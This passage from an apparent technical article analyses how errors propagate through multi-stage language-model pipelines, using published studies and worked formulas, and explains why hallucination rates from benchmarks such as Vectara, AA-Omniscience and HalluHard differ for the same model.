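*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a working pipeline in enough detail to apply the formula. The benchmark tests AI systems that review scientific papers, using human reviews as the reference. Because human reviewers also make mistakes, a pipeline of language models tries to filter out their mistaken comments. It splits each review into single opinions and assigns each one to a category, such as experimental design. When the reviewed paper's authors dispute an opinion, a later stage judges which side was right by reading the meta-review, a summary of the discussion published with the decision on the paper.

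Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers. Weighted by length, 89.01% of the disputed comments reached the judging stage with correct upstream output. The judgement was wrong for 31.41% of those and for 47.45% of the rest. This gives an e of 10.99%, and the final error is

0.1099 × 47.45% + 0.8901 × 31.41% = 5.2% + 28.0% = 33.2%

About 15.7% of the final errors therefore follow an imperfect input. Perfect upstream output wouldn't remove all of these, because the judging stage makes many mistakes even when its input is correct. Under the formula, the final error rate would fall by 0.1099 × 16.04, or 1.8 points, which is about 5% of the final errors.

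Even 5% is probably too high. The calculation assumes that the repaired comments would be misjudged only as often as the comments that were already clean. But a vague comment, like the illegible invoice, may make both stages fail separately. The saving would shrink to 0.8 points if 40% of the repaired comments were still misjudged, and to zero if 47.45% were.

Deng and colleagues give the same warning, and their data support it. Errors were concentrated in difficult papers. The judgements were entirely correct for 48% of the papers, entirely incorrect for 18%, and between 40% and 60% correct for only 12%.

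Most of the room for improvement is in the judging stage, which agreed with the students on 79.8% of accepted papers but only 50.0% of rejected ones. The meta-review of a rejected paper is negative overall and often doesn't settle the dispute being judged. When it didn't, the students tended to side with the reviewer. Some of the measured error may therefore be in the students' labels, and fixing earlier stages could not remove it.

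The pipeline also settles disputes between reviewers, and the formula gives an implausible result for this step. The judgement was wrong for 24.6% of clean inputs but only 18.6% of all inputs, so by the formula, perfect upstream output would raise the error rate by six points. Only two entries had imperfect input, and the pipeline happened to judge most of that text correctly. When the upstream stage is reliable, there are few wrong inputs to estimate p from.

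### Replacing recognised text with correct text

Replacing a stage's output with a correct version avoids the need to estimate p. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for text recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text. Its benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages from sources such as textbooks, contracts and newspapers. After the software converts the pages, a retriever picks the two passages that best match a question, and a language model answers from them. The score is F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the answer's words match those of the reference answer.

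With text that human annotators had corrected, the pipeline scored 36.1. With the best recognition system, it scored 31.1. Perfect recognition would therefore add 5 points, and anyone hoping for a score much above 36 would have to change the retriever or the answering model. (F1 also penalises correct answers in unexpected wording, so a score of 36 doesn't mean that 64% of answers were wrong.)

How much a perfect first stage helps depends on the stages after it. When the researchers skipped retrieval and gave the answering models the right page, correct text raised the score by 6.4 points, from 37.5 to 43.9. Improving the retriever might therefore increase the benefit of better text recognition.

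The recognition systems' error scores poorly predicted the final result. These scores use edit distance, which measures how much of the text would have to change to be correct. GOT and Marker had nearly the same edit distance, 0.27 and 0.28, but the pipeline scored 24.6 with GOT and 29.5 with Marker. MinerU's text was more accurate than Marker's, with an edit distance of 0.24, but the retriever found less of the necessary evidence in it. Edit distance treats all characters alike, so a wrong digit in a sales table counts the same as one in a page number.

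Many recognition errors also did no harm. In tests with heavily damaged text, about half of the correct answers from a model with 7 billion parameters came from questions whose evidence contained errors. A model with 72 billion parameters answered correctly despite such errors more often. Part of this tolerance comes from the test's definition, which counts evidence as damaged when less than 95% of it matches the original, even if the words needed to answer the question are intact.

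### Corrected parts that made captions worse

Researchers used replacement to find weak components well before pipelines of large language models existed. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words describing the photograph, a language model used them to write 500 possible captions without access to the photograph, and a ranker chose one. Paid workers corrected the output of one component, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and other workers rated the new captions. The table gives the results for 1,000 photographs.

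| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Candidate captions (removing nonsense and bad grammar) | 59.3% |
| The choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All of these | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop of 0.7 points is only seven photographs and could be chance, but the researchers saw that a correct activity sometimes led the language model to produce a caption such as "A woman holding an office", because it had no sensible sentence for that activity. In the formula, the correction lowered e but raised q, because the next component handled the correct input badly.

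The ranker was the most valuable component to improve, although the system's designers had expected it to be the detector. The ranker is the last stage, so no later stage can undo its improvements. But it can only choose from the captions it receives, and workers found a satisfactory caption among the ten candidates for only 80.8% of the photographs. Cleaning up the candidate captions helped little because most captions with bad language also had other faults.

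### Handoffs that lose information without a false statement

A stage can also make the final answer wrong by leaving something out, even when everything in its output is true. Suppose the bakery chain's £60,000 for last year covers only eleven months, because its accounts began in February. The extractor reports both years' totals correctly but leaves out the note about the missing month. The analyst then reports that flour costs rose by just under 2%, although average monthly spending on flour fell by about 7%.

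The extractor's hallucination rate is zero in this example, so eliminating hallucinations from its output would not have helped. If "wrong" means false, the formula counts the run as a failure after a right input and adds it to q, and the owner may spend money on a better analyst.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost through handoffs when no errors are planted. They gave mathematics problems to 21 open models arranged in pipelines of several calls. In one version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the other, it also saw the original problem. Both versions used the same models, stage instructions and output length limit. The "tax" is the accuracy when later stages see the original problem minus the accuracy when they don't.

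In the main comparison, the largest loss in accuracy from hiding the problem from later stages was 40.5 points. Gemma 3 12B solved 55.5% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions, when later stages could see the problem and 15.0% when they couldn't. The newer Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points on the same benchmark. Most losses were smaller. They averaged 15.2 points in pipelines where a stage was instructed to condense the problem and 3.9 points where it was instructed to restate the problem more fully.

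One stage's instruction could account for much of the loss. In a three-call pipeline, Bu and colleagues changed only what information the instruction told a stage to keep and whether the stage should write that information as prose or as a list. The table gives the tax for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and the relationships between quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
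| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Under the instruction with the highest tax, a stage might reduce a problem about two trains to two speeds and a distance, omitting that one train left an hour later. Telling the stage to include "every relationship stated between them" cut the tax on lists from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same addition lowered the tax for all nine models tested with it on MATH-500.

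Showing the problem again also makes the prompt longer, which alone might change the results. To test this, the researchers ran a placebo that kept the problem's layout but replaced its words with blanks, leaving at most one word. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, yet accuracy fell by half a point to one point on the three models tested. The gain therefore probably came from the problem's content. The researchers ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, and not on MATH-500, where the 40.5 points come from.

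The tax measures more than omissions. A stage that can read the problem can also correct a false statement from an earlier stage, or ignore the earlier work and solve the problem itself. Bu and colleagues did not count the false statements in the handoffs. The experiment with instructions is better evidence that omissions matter, because most of the loss disappeared with the addition of a few words about what to keep.

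For problems like these, the best repair may be to replace the pipeline with a single call. Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of MATH-500 in a single call. Across all models, the main four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, even with the problem visible at every stage. The tax was smaller on the one non-mathematical task the researchers could measure cleanly, although only two models provided usable comparisons.

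### A sealed prediction about which stage needs help

Bu and colleagues had hoped to predict from the instructions alone which stage would perform worse after a condensed handoff. They expected a stage told to output only arithmetic expressions to perform worse, and a stage free to reason step by step to infer the missing information. Before running two new pipelines, they fixed seven predictions and the criteria for judging them.

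One of the new pipelines contained two identical condensed handoffs, one to a stage that was free to reason and one to a restricted stage. On all four models, the unrestricted stage gained more from seeing the problem. For Gemma 3 12B, it gained 46.0 points and the restricted stage gained 9.0. Four of the sealed predictions could distinguish the rule from a simpler rival. Three of those failed and the test of the fourth was void, so the researchers rejected the rule.

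The stage that was allowed to reason also did most of the solving, which may be why it needed the problem more. A designer relying on a plausible reading of the prompts would have chosen the wrong stage to fix. Bu and colleagues now recommend measuring one stage at a time.

The effect of a repair can depend greatly on which stage receives it. In another pipeline they measured, the second stage condensed its output for the third. Showing the problem to the third stage alone raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly all of the 25.0 points gained by showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage alone lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, presumably because that stage still condensed whatever it received.

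For all seven models on MATH-500, helping the stage before the loss was worse than doing nothing. With 200 problems, a difference of a few points for any one model could be chance, but seven results in the same direction are unlikely to be. On GSM-Hard, helping that stage was worse for only three of the seven models.

### Early errors and late errors

Later errors appear to do more harm than earlier ones in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), whereas the handoff checks in the financial pipeline suggest repairing errors early, before later agents hide them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B had written for school mathematics problems, then had the model continue from the error. In four-step solutions, a wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points in step 2, 29.6 in step 3 and 51.7 in step 4.

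The researchers suggest that a model commits to a line of reasoning and then stops checking it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that step 4 is the last step, so a wrong number there will often become the answer even if the model checks every step equally well.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. An appendix to the same paper gives drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean that an error's position hardly matters. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

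Even if the larger differences are right, they don't conflict with the case for early checks. Qwen had access to the original question throughout, so it could recalculate a wrong number from step 2. An early error is less dangerous when later stages can check it. The agents in the financial pipeline couldn't do this because they didn't have the filings.

Which stage to fix also depends on how often each stage goes wrong, which planting errors can't measure. By the paper's main figures, preventing one error at step 4 helps about 3.5 times as much as preventing one at step 2. Fixing step 2 still helps more if errors there are more than 3.5 times as common as errors at step 4. By the appendix's figures, the step with more errors would nearly always be the one to fix.

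### What happened when only the planner changed

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) counted the errors that models made on their own at each stage. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic gave the final answer. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight arrangements.

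The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8%, for Gemini on programming questions, to 40.5%, for GPT-4o on AGIEval, a set of questions from school and university entrance exams. Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, because most of the failures that later stages didn't repair began there. But the scoring rule favours that conclusion. When all three stages are wrong, it counts the failure as the planner's, even if the question is so hard that the other two stages would have failed on their own.

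Later stages also corrected many of the planner's errors. In the two arrangements where GPT-4o was the planner, an average of 16.0% of the final answers on AGIEval were wrong. Depending on the model, executors corrected a wrong answer in 1.3% to 10.0% of cases and critics in 2.7% to 5.2%. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 0.25% to 1.9% of cases. Barrak doesn't say what these are percentages of, but they are probably percentages of all questions, because the error rate could hardly have fallen from 40.5% to 16.0% if executors and critics had corrected at most a tenth of the wrong answers they received.

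Two of the eight arrangements used Gemini as the executor and critic and differed only in the planner, which was Claude in one and Gemini in the other. Comparing them shows how much improving an upstream stage helped. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when Gemini replaced Claude as the planner.

| Questions | Fall in planner errors | Fall in final errors |
|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exams) | 6.1 | 3.1 |
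| LogiQA (logic) | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| PythonIO (programming) | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Between a quarter and a half of the improvement reached the final answer. Each model's error rate as planner is an average over every arrangement in which it had that role, but this should matter little because the planner saw only the question. The bigger problem is that the numbers are small, since the falls in final errors amount to eight questions, five questions and one question.

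In another pair of arrangements that differ only in the critic, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini reduced final errors on AGIEval by 1.1 points, or three questions. This reduction is smaller than the one from improving the planner, which gives Barrak's conclusion some support, but the two changes replaced different models. We can't make the same comparison on LogiQA because the paper gives two scores, 82.3% and 85.5%, for the version with GPT-4o as critic.

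### A replacement test for a single stage

A designer can find out what a repair is worth with a test that combines replacement with a trial of the repair itself.

1. Run the unchanged pipeline on a fixed set of items. For each item, record whether the stage's output was right and whether the final output was right. This gives e, p and q.
2. Replace the stage's output with a correct one on every item and rerun the later stages. The fall in final errors shows how much a perfect version of the stage would gain.
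3. Install the real repair, measure the stage's new error rate and calculate the predicted gain, d·(p − q).
4. Rerun the whole pipeline on the same items.
5. Compare the predicted gain with the observed one.

If the first stage of pipeline B had always been correct, 20 of the 1,000 runs would have ended in a wrong output instead of 76, an improvement of 5.6 percentage points. If the owner needs a larger improvement, the test can end there, because the repair has to be made elsewhere. Otherwise, halving the first stage's errors should reduce the final error rate by 2.8 points.

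If the repair saves only 0.3, the reason can usually be found in the repaired runs. If few of them had ended wrong before the repair, it mostly removed errors that the second stage was already catching. If many had ended wrong and still do, those items were probably hard for both stages, and p − q overstated the effect of the input. The shortfall may also come from runs that ended correctly before the repair and now fail, as happened with some of the corrected activities in the photograph captions.

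The replacement outputs should contain everything the later stages need, since a list of true but insufficient facts would make the stage look less important than it is. They should also follow the stage's usual format and include only work that stage normally does. If the person who corrects the extractor's notes also calculates the rise in flour costs, which is the analyst's job, the improvement attributed to the extractor will include the analyst's work.

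A fully correct output is not always the best one for an imperfect pipeline. In the captioning system, correcting only the objects gave slightly better results than correcting both objects and activities. The gain from replacing a stage's output with the correct one is therefore a practical limit on what making that stage more accurate can achieve, but a repair that suits the later stages unusually well could exceed it.

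This test also needs a control run, which is a rerun of the unchanged pipeline. If 15 of 1,000 items improve and 15 get worse in that run, a net gain of three items after a repair could easily be chance, but a net gain of 28 is probably real.

Human corrections are the main expense. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on all the corrections and ratings for 1,000 photographs. Of that, $900 went on correcting the candidate captions, the least valuable of the three components to fix. Correcting the ranker's choices cost $250 and revealed the largest gain.

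## The same model on different hallucination benchmarks

The replacement test starts with someone grading a stage's outputs to find e, the share that are wrong. Companies publish hallucination rates for most well-known models, but the rates for one model can differ widely, so a designer can't simply use one as e. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal benchmark and changed it to 2% within hours. In the same month, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a report by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave the model a rate of 51%.

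Both companies may have measured correctly, because they ran different tests. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the model's system card how it ran its evaluations. OpenAI also says in its post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so customers may use a different setting from the one that produced a score. Other benchmark makers publish enough detail to explain such differences in scores.

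### Unsupported by a text, or false about the world

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes factuality, which is truth about the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the input. A statement can have one without the other. If the miller's invoice has a typo in the amount and the bakery's extractor copies it, the extracted figure is faithful but false. If the extractor guesses the true amount instead, the figure is correct but doesn't match the invoice.

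Vectara, which sells tools for AI systems that search documents, measures faithfulness. It gives a model an article and asks for a summary that uses only the article, without adding even correct background knowledge. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores the summary from 0 to 1, and the whole summary counts as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures how accurately models recall facts. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources.

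HalluHard combines the two. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and requires the model to cite sources for its factual claims. The judge searches the web for evidence and reads the full text of what it finds. C4DT's catalogue entry for the software, *HalluHard*, describes the judging as claim-based, with a separate mode for code. Presumably, then, a true claim can count against a model if the cited source doesn't support it.

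The three also treat refusals differently.

| Benchmark | What counts as a hallucination | The rate is a share of | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | A summary that the article doesn't support | Articles the model summarised | None, since Vectara reports refusals separately |
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong answer | Answers that were wrong, partial or declined | Lowers the rate |
| HalluHard | A claim without adequate support | Claims checked | Probably none, since a refusal makes no claims |

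Google DeepMind's FACTS suite reports a FACTS Score, the average accuracy over four benchmarks, rather than a hallucination rate (Google DeepMind, 2025). One of the benchmarks, Grounding, tests whether long answers stick to a document in the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 68.8 overall, 69.0 on Grounding and 46.1 on questions about images. The other two benchmarks must average about 80, so the overall score is a poor guide to any of the four except Grounding.

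No model has a published result on every benchmark, but Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has three published results. The HalluHard figures come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, and Gemini's rate on AA-Omniscience comes from DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

| Model | Benchmark | Date or version | Published figure |
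|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal benchmark | September 2026 | 2% (at first 4.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience | September 2026 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vectara | November 2025 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AA-Omniscience | Original question set | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS Grounding | December 2025 | 69.0% accuracy |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | HalluHard with web search | Early 2026 | About 30% |
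| Claude Opus 4.5 | HalluHard without web search | Early 2026 | About 60% |

Gemini's rank varies across benchmarks as much as its hallucination rate does. It came first in the FACTS results and had the best net score on AA-Omniscience among the models in the DeepLearning.AI article, but it missed Vectara's top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also exceeded 10% on Vectara's test, while the much lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with 3.3%. Extensive knowledge helps a model answer questions from memory, but it is less useful for summarizing an article and may even hurt if the model adds things it knows that the article doesn't mention.

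### One set of answers, four percentages

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 10. Its wrong answers are

- 30% of all questions (30 ÷ 100)
- 33% of the questions it attempted (30 ÷ 90)
- 75% of the questions it did not answer correctly (30 ÷ 40).

A reader could also subtract the model's accuracy from 100% and get 40%, which counts refusals as errors. Vectara's method corresponds to the 33% figure, but uses articles instead of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, uses the 75% figure, dividing wrong answers by the total of wrong, partial and unattempted ones. Most readers would probably expect the 30% figure, which none of these benchmarks reports as its hallucination rate.

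The DeepLearning.AI article makes this mistake. It describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" but reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be percentages of all questions, because they add up to more than 100%. The 88% is the share of wrong answers among the 46% of questions that Gemini did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. The benchmark's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, should then be about 13 or 14, and the article gives 13.

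The missing figures for newer models can be calculated the same way. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must have been wrong on about 22% of questions, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Gemini gave fewer correct answers than Claude but less than a quarter as many wrong ones.

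A rate with this denominator can rise even when a model makes no new false statements. If the model in the example correctly answers one question that it used to decline, it has 61 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 9 refusals, and its hallucination rate rises from 75% to 77%.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. On an earlier question set, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model that got 5 of 100 questions right, got 1 wrong and declined 94 would have that rate. It would rarely give false information, but it would also rarely be useful.

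### What each score rewards

If only accuracy counts, a model should always guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave this as a reason for penalising wrong answers when it launched the benchmark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues more generally that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing.

The incentive depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose guess has probability r of being right can expect to gain

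r − k·(1 − r)

This is positive when r is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses k = 1, so a guess is worth making when it is more likely right than wrong. An accountant who thinks a false figure is nine times as bad as a missing one would set k at 9 and want the model to guess only when it is at least 90% sure.

The hallucination rate alone has the opposite weakness to accuracy, since a model can reduce it to zero by declining every question. A lower rate is therefore a better sign when accuracy doesn't fall. GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rose by four percentage points. If GPT-5.6 Sol had answered half the questions correctly, it would have given 46 wrong answers in every 100, compared with about 23 for GPT-6 Astra.

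### How a new test set changes the rate

By 2025, the best models on Vectara's original leaderboard had become hard to tell apart. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* for August 2025 shows a hallucination rate of 0.6% for Finix-S1-32B. Vectara then replaced the 1,000 original articles with over 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and tested many of the same models again. Their rates were much higher. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the leader when the new leaderboard launched, had a rate of 3.3%, more than five times Finix's rate on the old articles.

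The models had not become worse, but the articles may not account for the whole increase, because Vectara also changed the prompt and possibly the version of its detector. Difficulty clearly matters, since rates within the new set were consistently higher for complex articles, such as extracts from technical manuals, and tended to rise with article length.

The mix of simple and complex articles therefore affects a model's overall hallucination rate. The new set is split almost evenly, with 3,792 simple articles and 3,939 complex ones. A hypothetical model that hallucinates 4% of the time when summarizing simple articles and 10% of the time when summarizing complex ones would have a rate of about 7% on this set. At a firm where nine out of ten documents are simple, its rate would be 4.6%.

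*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's error rate can vary with how often the papers it is asked about have been cited. The researchers gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. Every model's error rate exceeded 98% on papers with at most two citations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 17% on papers with more than 4,096.

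Zhong and colleagues sampled up to 100 papers from each combination of discipline and citation band, so their sample heavily overrepresents highly cited papers. Across the three models, about 86% of the names for an average paper in the sample were invented. Weighting each citation band by its size in the full collection of 1.92 million papers would raise that figure to about 95%.

The form of the question also affects the score. GPT-4o could name almost none of the people who wrote papers with at most two citations. But when Zhong and colleagues showed it four lists of authors and asked it to choose the correct one, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. Its score fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed well above chance. A stage that matches invoices to a list of known suppliers might make far fewer errors than one that has to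 produce the names without a list.

Removing questions affects some measures more than others. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, which nearly every model could answer. Suppose 20 of the 60 questions our example model got right are removed. Its wrong answers rise from 30% to 37.5% of all questions, and its net score falls from 30 to 12.5. Its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate remains 75%, because the denominator excludes right answers. Artificial Analysis warns that most models' net scores are lower on the new version because the questions changed, not because the models got worse.

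A model can get almost the same score on two samples of similar questions, though harder or easier questions give different scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private so that developers can't train on them. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

### When different measures agree on the ranking

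Zhong and colleagues also compared three formulas on the same answers. Each uses the number of names that match the real author list (m), the number the model invented (h) and the number it missed (u).

| Formula | Definition | 3 right, 2 invented, 2 missed | 3 right, 5 invented, 0 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-normalised | 1 − m ÷ (length of the longer list) | 40% | 62.5% |
| Jaccard | (h + u) ÷ (m + h + u) | 57% | 62.5% |
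| Harmonic | 2hu ÷ [(m + h)u + (m + u)h] | 40% | 0% |

The formulas ranked the 9,108 papers almost identically. Kendall's tau was above 0.95 for each pair of formulas. This statistic is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a value of 0.95 means that 97.5% of pairs of papers are in the same order in both rankings.

Most of this agreement follows from the algebra. If the model gives as many names as the paper has authors, then h equals u. The max-normalised and harmonic formulas both reduce to h ÷ (m + h), and the Jaccard formula reduces to 2h ÷ (m + 2h). The Jaccard value is higher, but it rises and falls with the other two, so all three formulas rank such papers in the same order. They can rank papers differently only when the lists differ in length, as in the last column of the table. In this study, invented and missing names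 were nearly equal in number. Many answers also contained no correct names, and those score 100% on every formula.

The high tau therefore shows that these three formulas agree when the task, answers and matching program are the same. That result is for papers, and the order of the models was less stable across the formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower average error than DeepSeek-R1 on the max-normalised formula (83% against 85%) and the Jaccard formula (85% against 87%), but a slightly higher one on the harmonic formula (81% against 80%).

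Two benchmarks are more likely to rank models differently when one formula depends on something the other ignores. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 refusals makes fewer false statements than a model with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 refusals. But under AA-Omniscience's definition, the first model's hallucination rate is 75% and the second's is 50%, because the definition also depends on how many questions each model gets right.

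A different judge can also change the result. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by researchers at Vectara and elsewhere, introduces FaithJudge to replace HHEM because existing detectors have limitations. FaithJudge is a language model that first reads several other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that FaithJudge agrees with human labels much more often than detectors such as HHEM. The comparison uses FaithBench, which focuses on summaries that detectors disagree about, so HHEM probably does better on ordinary ones.

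An imperfect detector can still rank models correctly. Suppose it flags 80% of summaries that contain hallucinations and 3% of those that don't. A model that hallucinates in 3% of its summaries would have a measured rate of 5.3%, and one that hallucinates in 6% would have a measured rate of 7.6%. The order is right, but the second model's measured rate is about 1.4 times the first's, when its true rate is twice as high. If the better model's style leads the detector to flag 6% of its hallucination-free summaries instead of 3%, its measured rate rises to 8.2% and it falls to second place.

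### Using a published rate as a stage's error rate

A designer can choose between models using only a reliable ranking, but needs the actual value of e to calculate a pipeline's final error, e·p + (1 − e)·q. A published rate can be used as e only if the benchmark resembles the stage in its inputs, definition of an error and treatment of refusals.

Vectara's 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro would be a reasonable first estimate for a stage that summarises long business documents under similar instructions. Vectara judges each summary as a whole, as the formula requires. The pipeline would also have to treat refusals separately, for example by passing the document to a person. If the next stage had pipeline A's failure rates (p = 90%, q = 2%), about 14.0% of the final outputs would be wrong. With pipeline B's rates (p = 30%, q = 2%), about 5.8% would be. The firm's documents may be easier or harder than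 Vectara's, so the designer should still grade a sample.

Gemini's 88% on AA-Omniscience would be a bad estimate of the error rate of the bakery's extractor. Using it as e in the formula would imply that pipeline B delivers a wrong letter 27% of the time. Converting it to a share of all questions, about 40%, corrects the denominator, but the benchmark still tests what a model remembers, while the extractor is given the invoices. Access to sources can make a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard was about half as high with web search.

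HalluHard's own rates can't serve as e either, because they appear to be shares of claims.

Refusals need a term of their own when they go on to the next stage. Let s be the share of runs in which the upstream stage gives no answer, and r the failure rate after a missing answer. Then

final error = e·p + s·r + (1 − e − s)·q

The extra term can determine which model is better. The table covers a pipeline whose first stage answers questions like those in AA-Omniscience from memory and whose second stage has pipeline A's p and q. It uses the shares calculated earlier for version 1.1 and treats partial answers as missing.

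| Model | Wrong (e) | No full answer (s) | Final error if r is 10% | Final error if r is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22% | 10% | 22.2% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5% | 37% | 9.0% | 34.8% |

If the next stage can usually recover from a missing answer, for instance by looking it up, Gemini is the better choice because it gives far fewer false answers. If a missing answer usually ruins the result, Claude is better despite its false answers. The two are equally good when r is about 59%. Leaderboards can't provide r because it depends on the rest of the pipeline, but a designer can measure it by removing the model's answers on a set of test items and rerunning the later stages.

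## How the choice of formula changes the verdict

A designer who has measured e, p and q must still decide how to summarise them. Researchers use many formulas for this, often under similar names. The table compares ten metrics from the studies discussed so far. "Traced" means researchers followed individual errors from one stage to a later one.

| Metric | Unit counted | Errors | Divided by | Traced? | Better when |
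|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate (Singh and Pawar) | Altered figures | Planted | All altered figures | Yes | Lower |
| Error propagation reduction (Mishra) | Wrong final answers | Planted | Wrong final answers without the system | No | Higher |
| Amplification factor (Jamshidi and colleagues) | Average claim score | Natural | First agent's score | No | Lower |
| Amplification factor (Jamshidi) | Hallucination rate per claim | Mostly from attackers | Rate in the first round | No | Lower |
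| Propagation resistance (Jamshidi) | Hallucination rate per claim | Mostly from attackers | Number of agents and rounds | No | Higher |
| Task-level factor (Kim and colleagues) | Failed tasks | Natural | Single agent's failure rate | No | Lower |
| Trace-level factor (Kim and colleagues) | Apparently tokens | Natural | Single agent's value | Unclear | Lower |
| Persistence ratio (Ding and colleagues) | Hallucinations that reappear | Natural | Hallucinations introduced | Yes | Lower |
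| Cross-contamination ratio (Ding and colleagues) | Reuses as a premise | Natural | Opportunities for reuse | Yes | Lower |
| Propagated actions (Zhan and colleagues) | Planned actions | Natural | All planned actions | Yes | Lower |

The abbreviation "HPR" stands for hallucination persistence ratio in the medical benchmark and hallucination propagation resistance in the study of six agents. A higher value is worse for the first measure and better for the second, but subtracting one measure from 100% doesn't give the other. For example, if a group of agents repeats the same five false claims in every hundred, round after round, its persistence ratio is 100% and its propagation resistance is 95%.

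### A repair that raises the ratio

Four simple metrics give different verdicts on pipelines A and B, and on a version of A whose first stage makes half as many errors.

| | Final error | Last-to-first ratio | Last minus first | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 10.8% | 1.08 | +0.8 points | 88 points |
| Pipeline B | 7.6% | 0.38 | −12.4 points | 28 points |
| Pipeline A, repaired | 6.4% | 1.28 | +1.4 points | 88 points |

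The repaired pipeline delivers the fewest wrong letters of the three, but it has the worst ratio and the worst difference. The reason is clear when the final error is divided by e:

last-to-first ratio = (p − q) + q ÷ e

The repair changes only e. The second stage still makes mistakes on about 2% of the correct inputs it receives, and the ratio now divides those mistakes by fewer first-stage errors. In 1,000 runs, first-stage errors fall from 100 to 50 and final errors from 108 to 64. There are 44 fewer wrong letters, but the ratio rises from 1.08 to 1.28.

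If the extractor improved to a 1% error rate, the ratio would reach 2.88, although the final error rate would be only 2.9%. If the extractor worsened to a 30% error rate, the ratio would drop to 0.95, which studies using such ratios would call attenuation, although 28.4% of the letters would be wrong. For these values of p and q, the ratio is above 1 whenever the first stage's error rate is below 16.7%.

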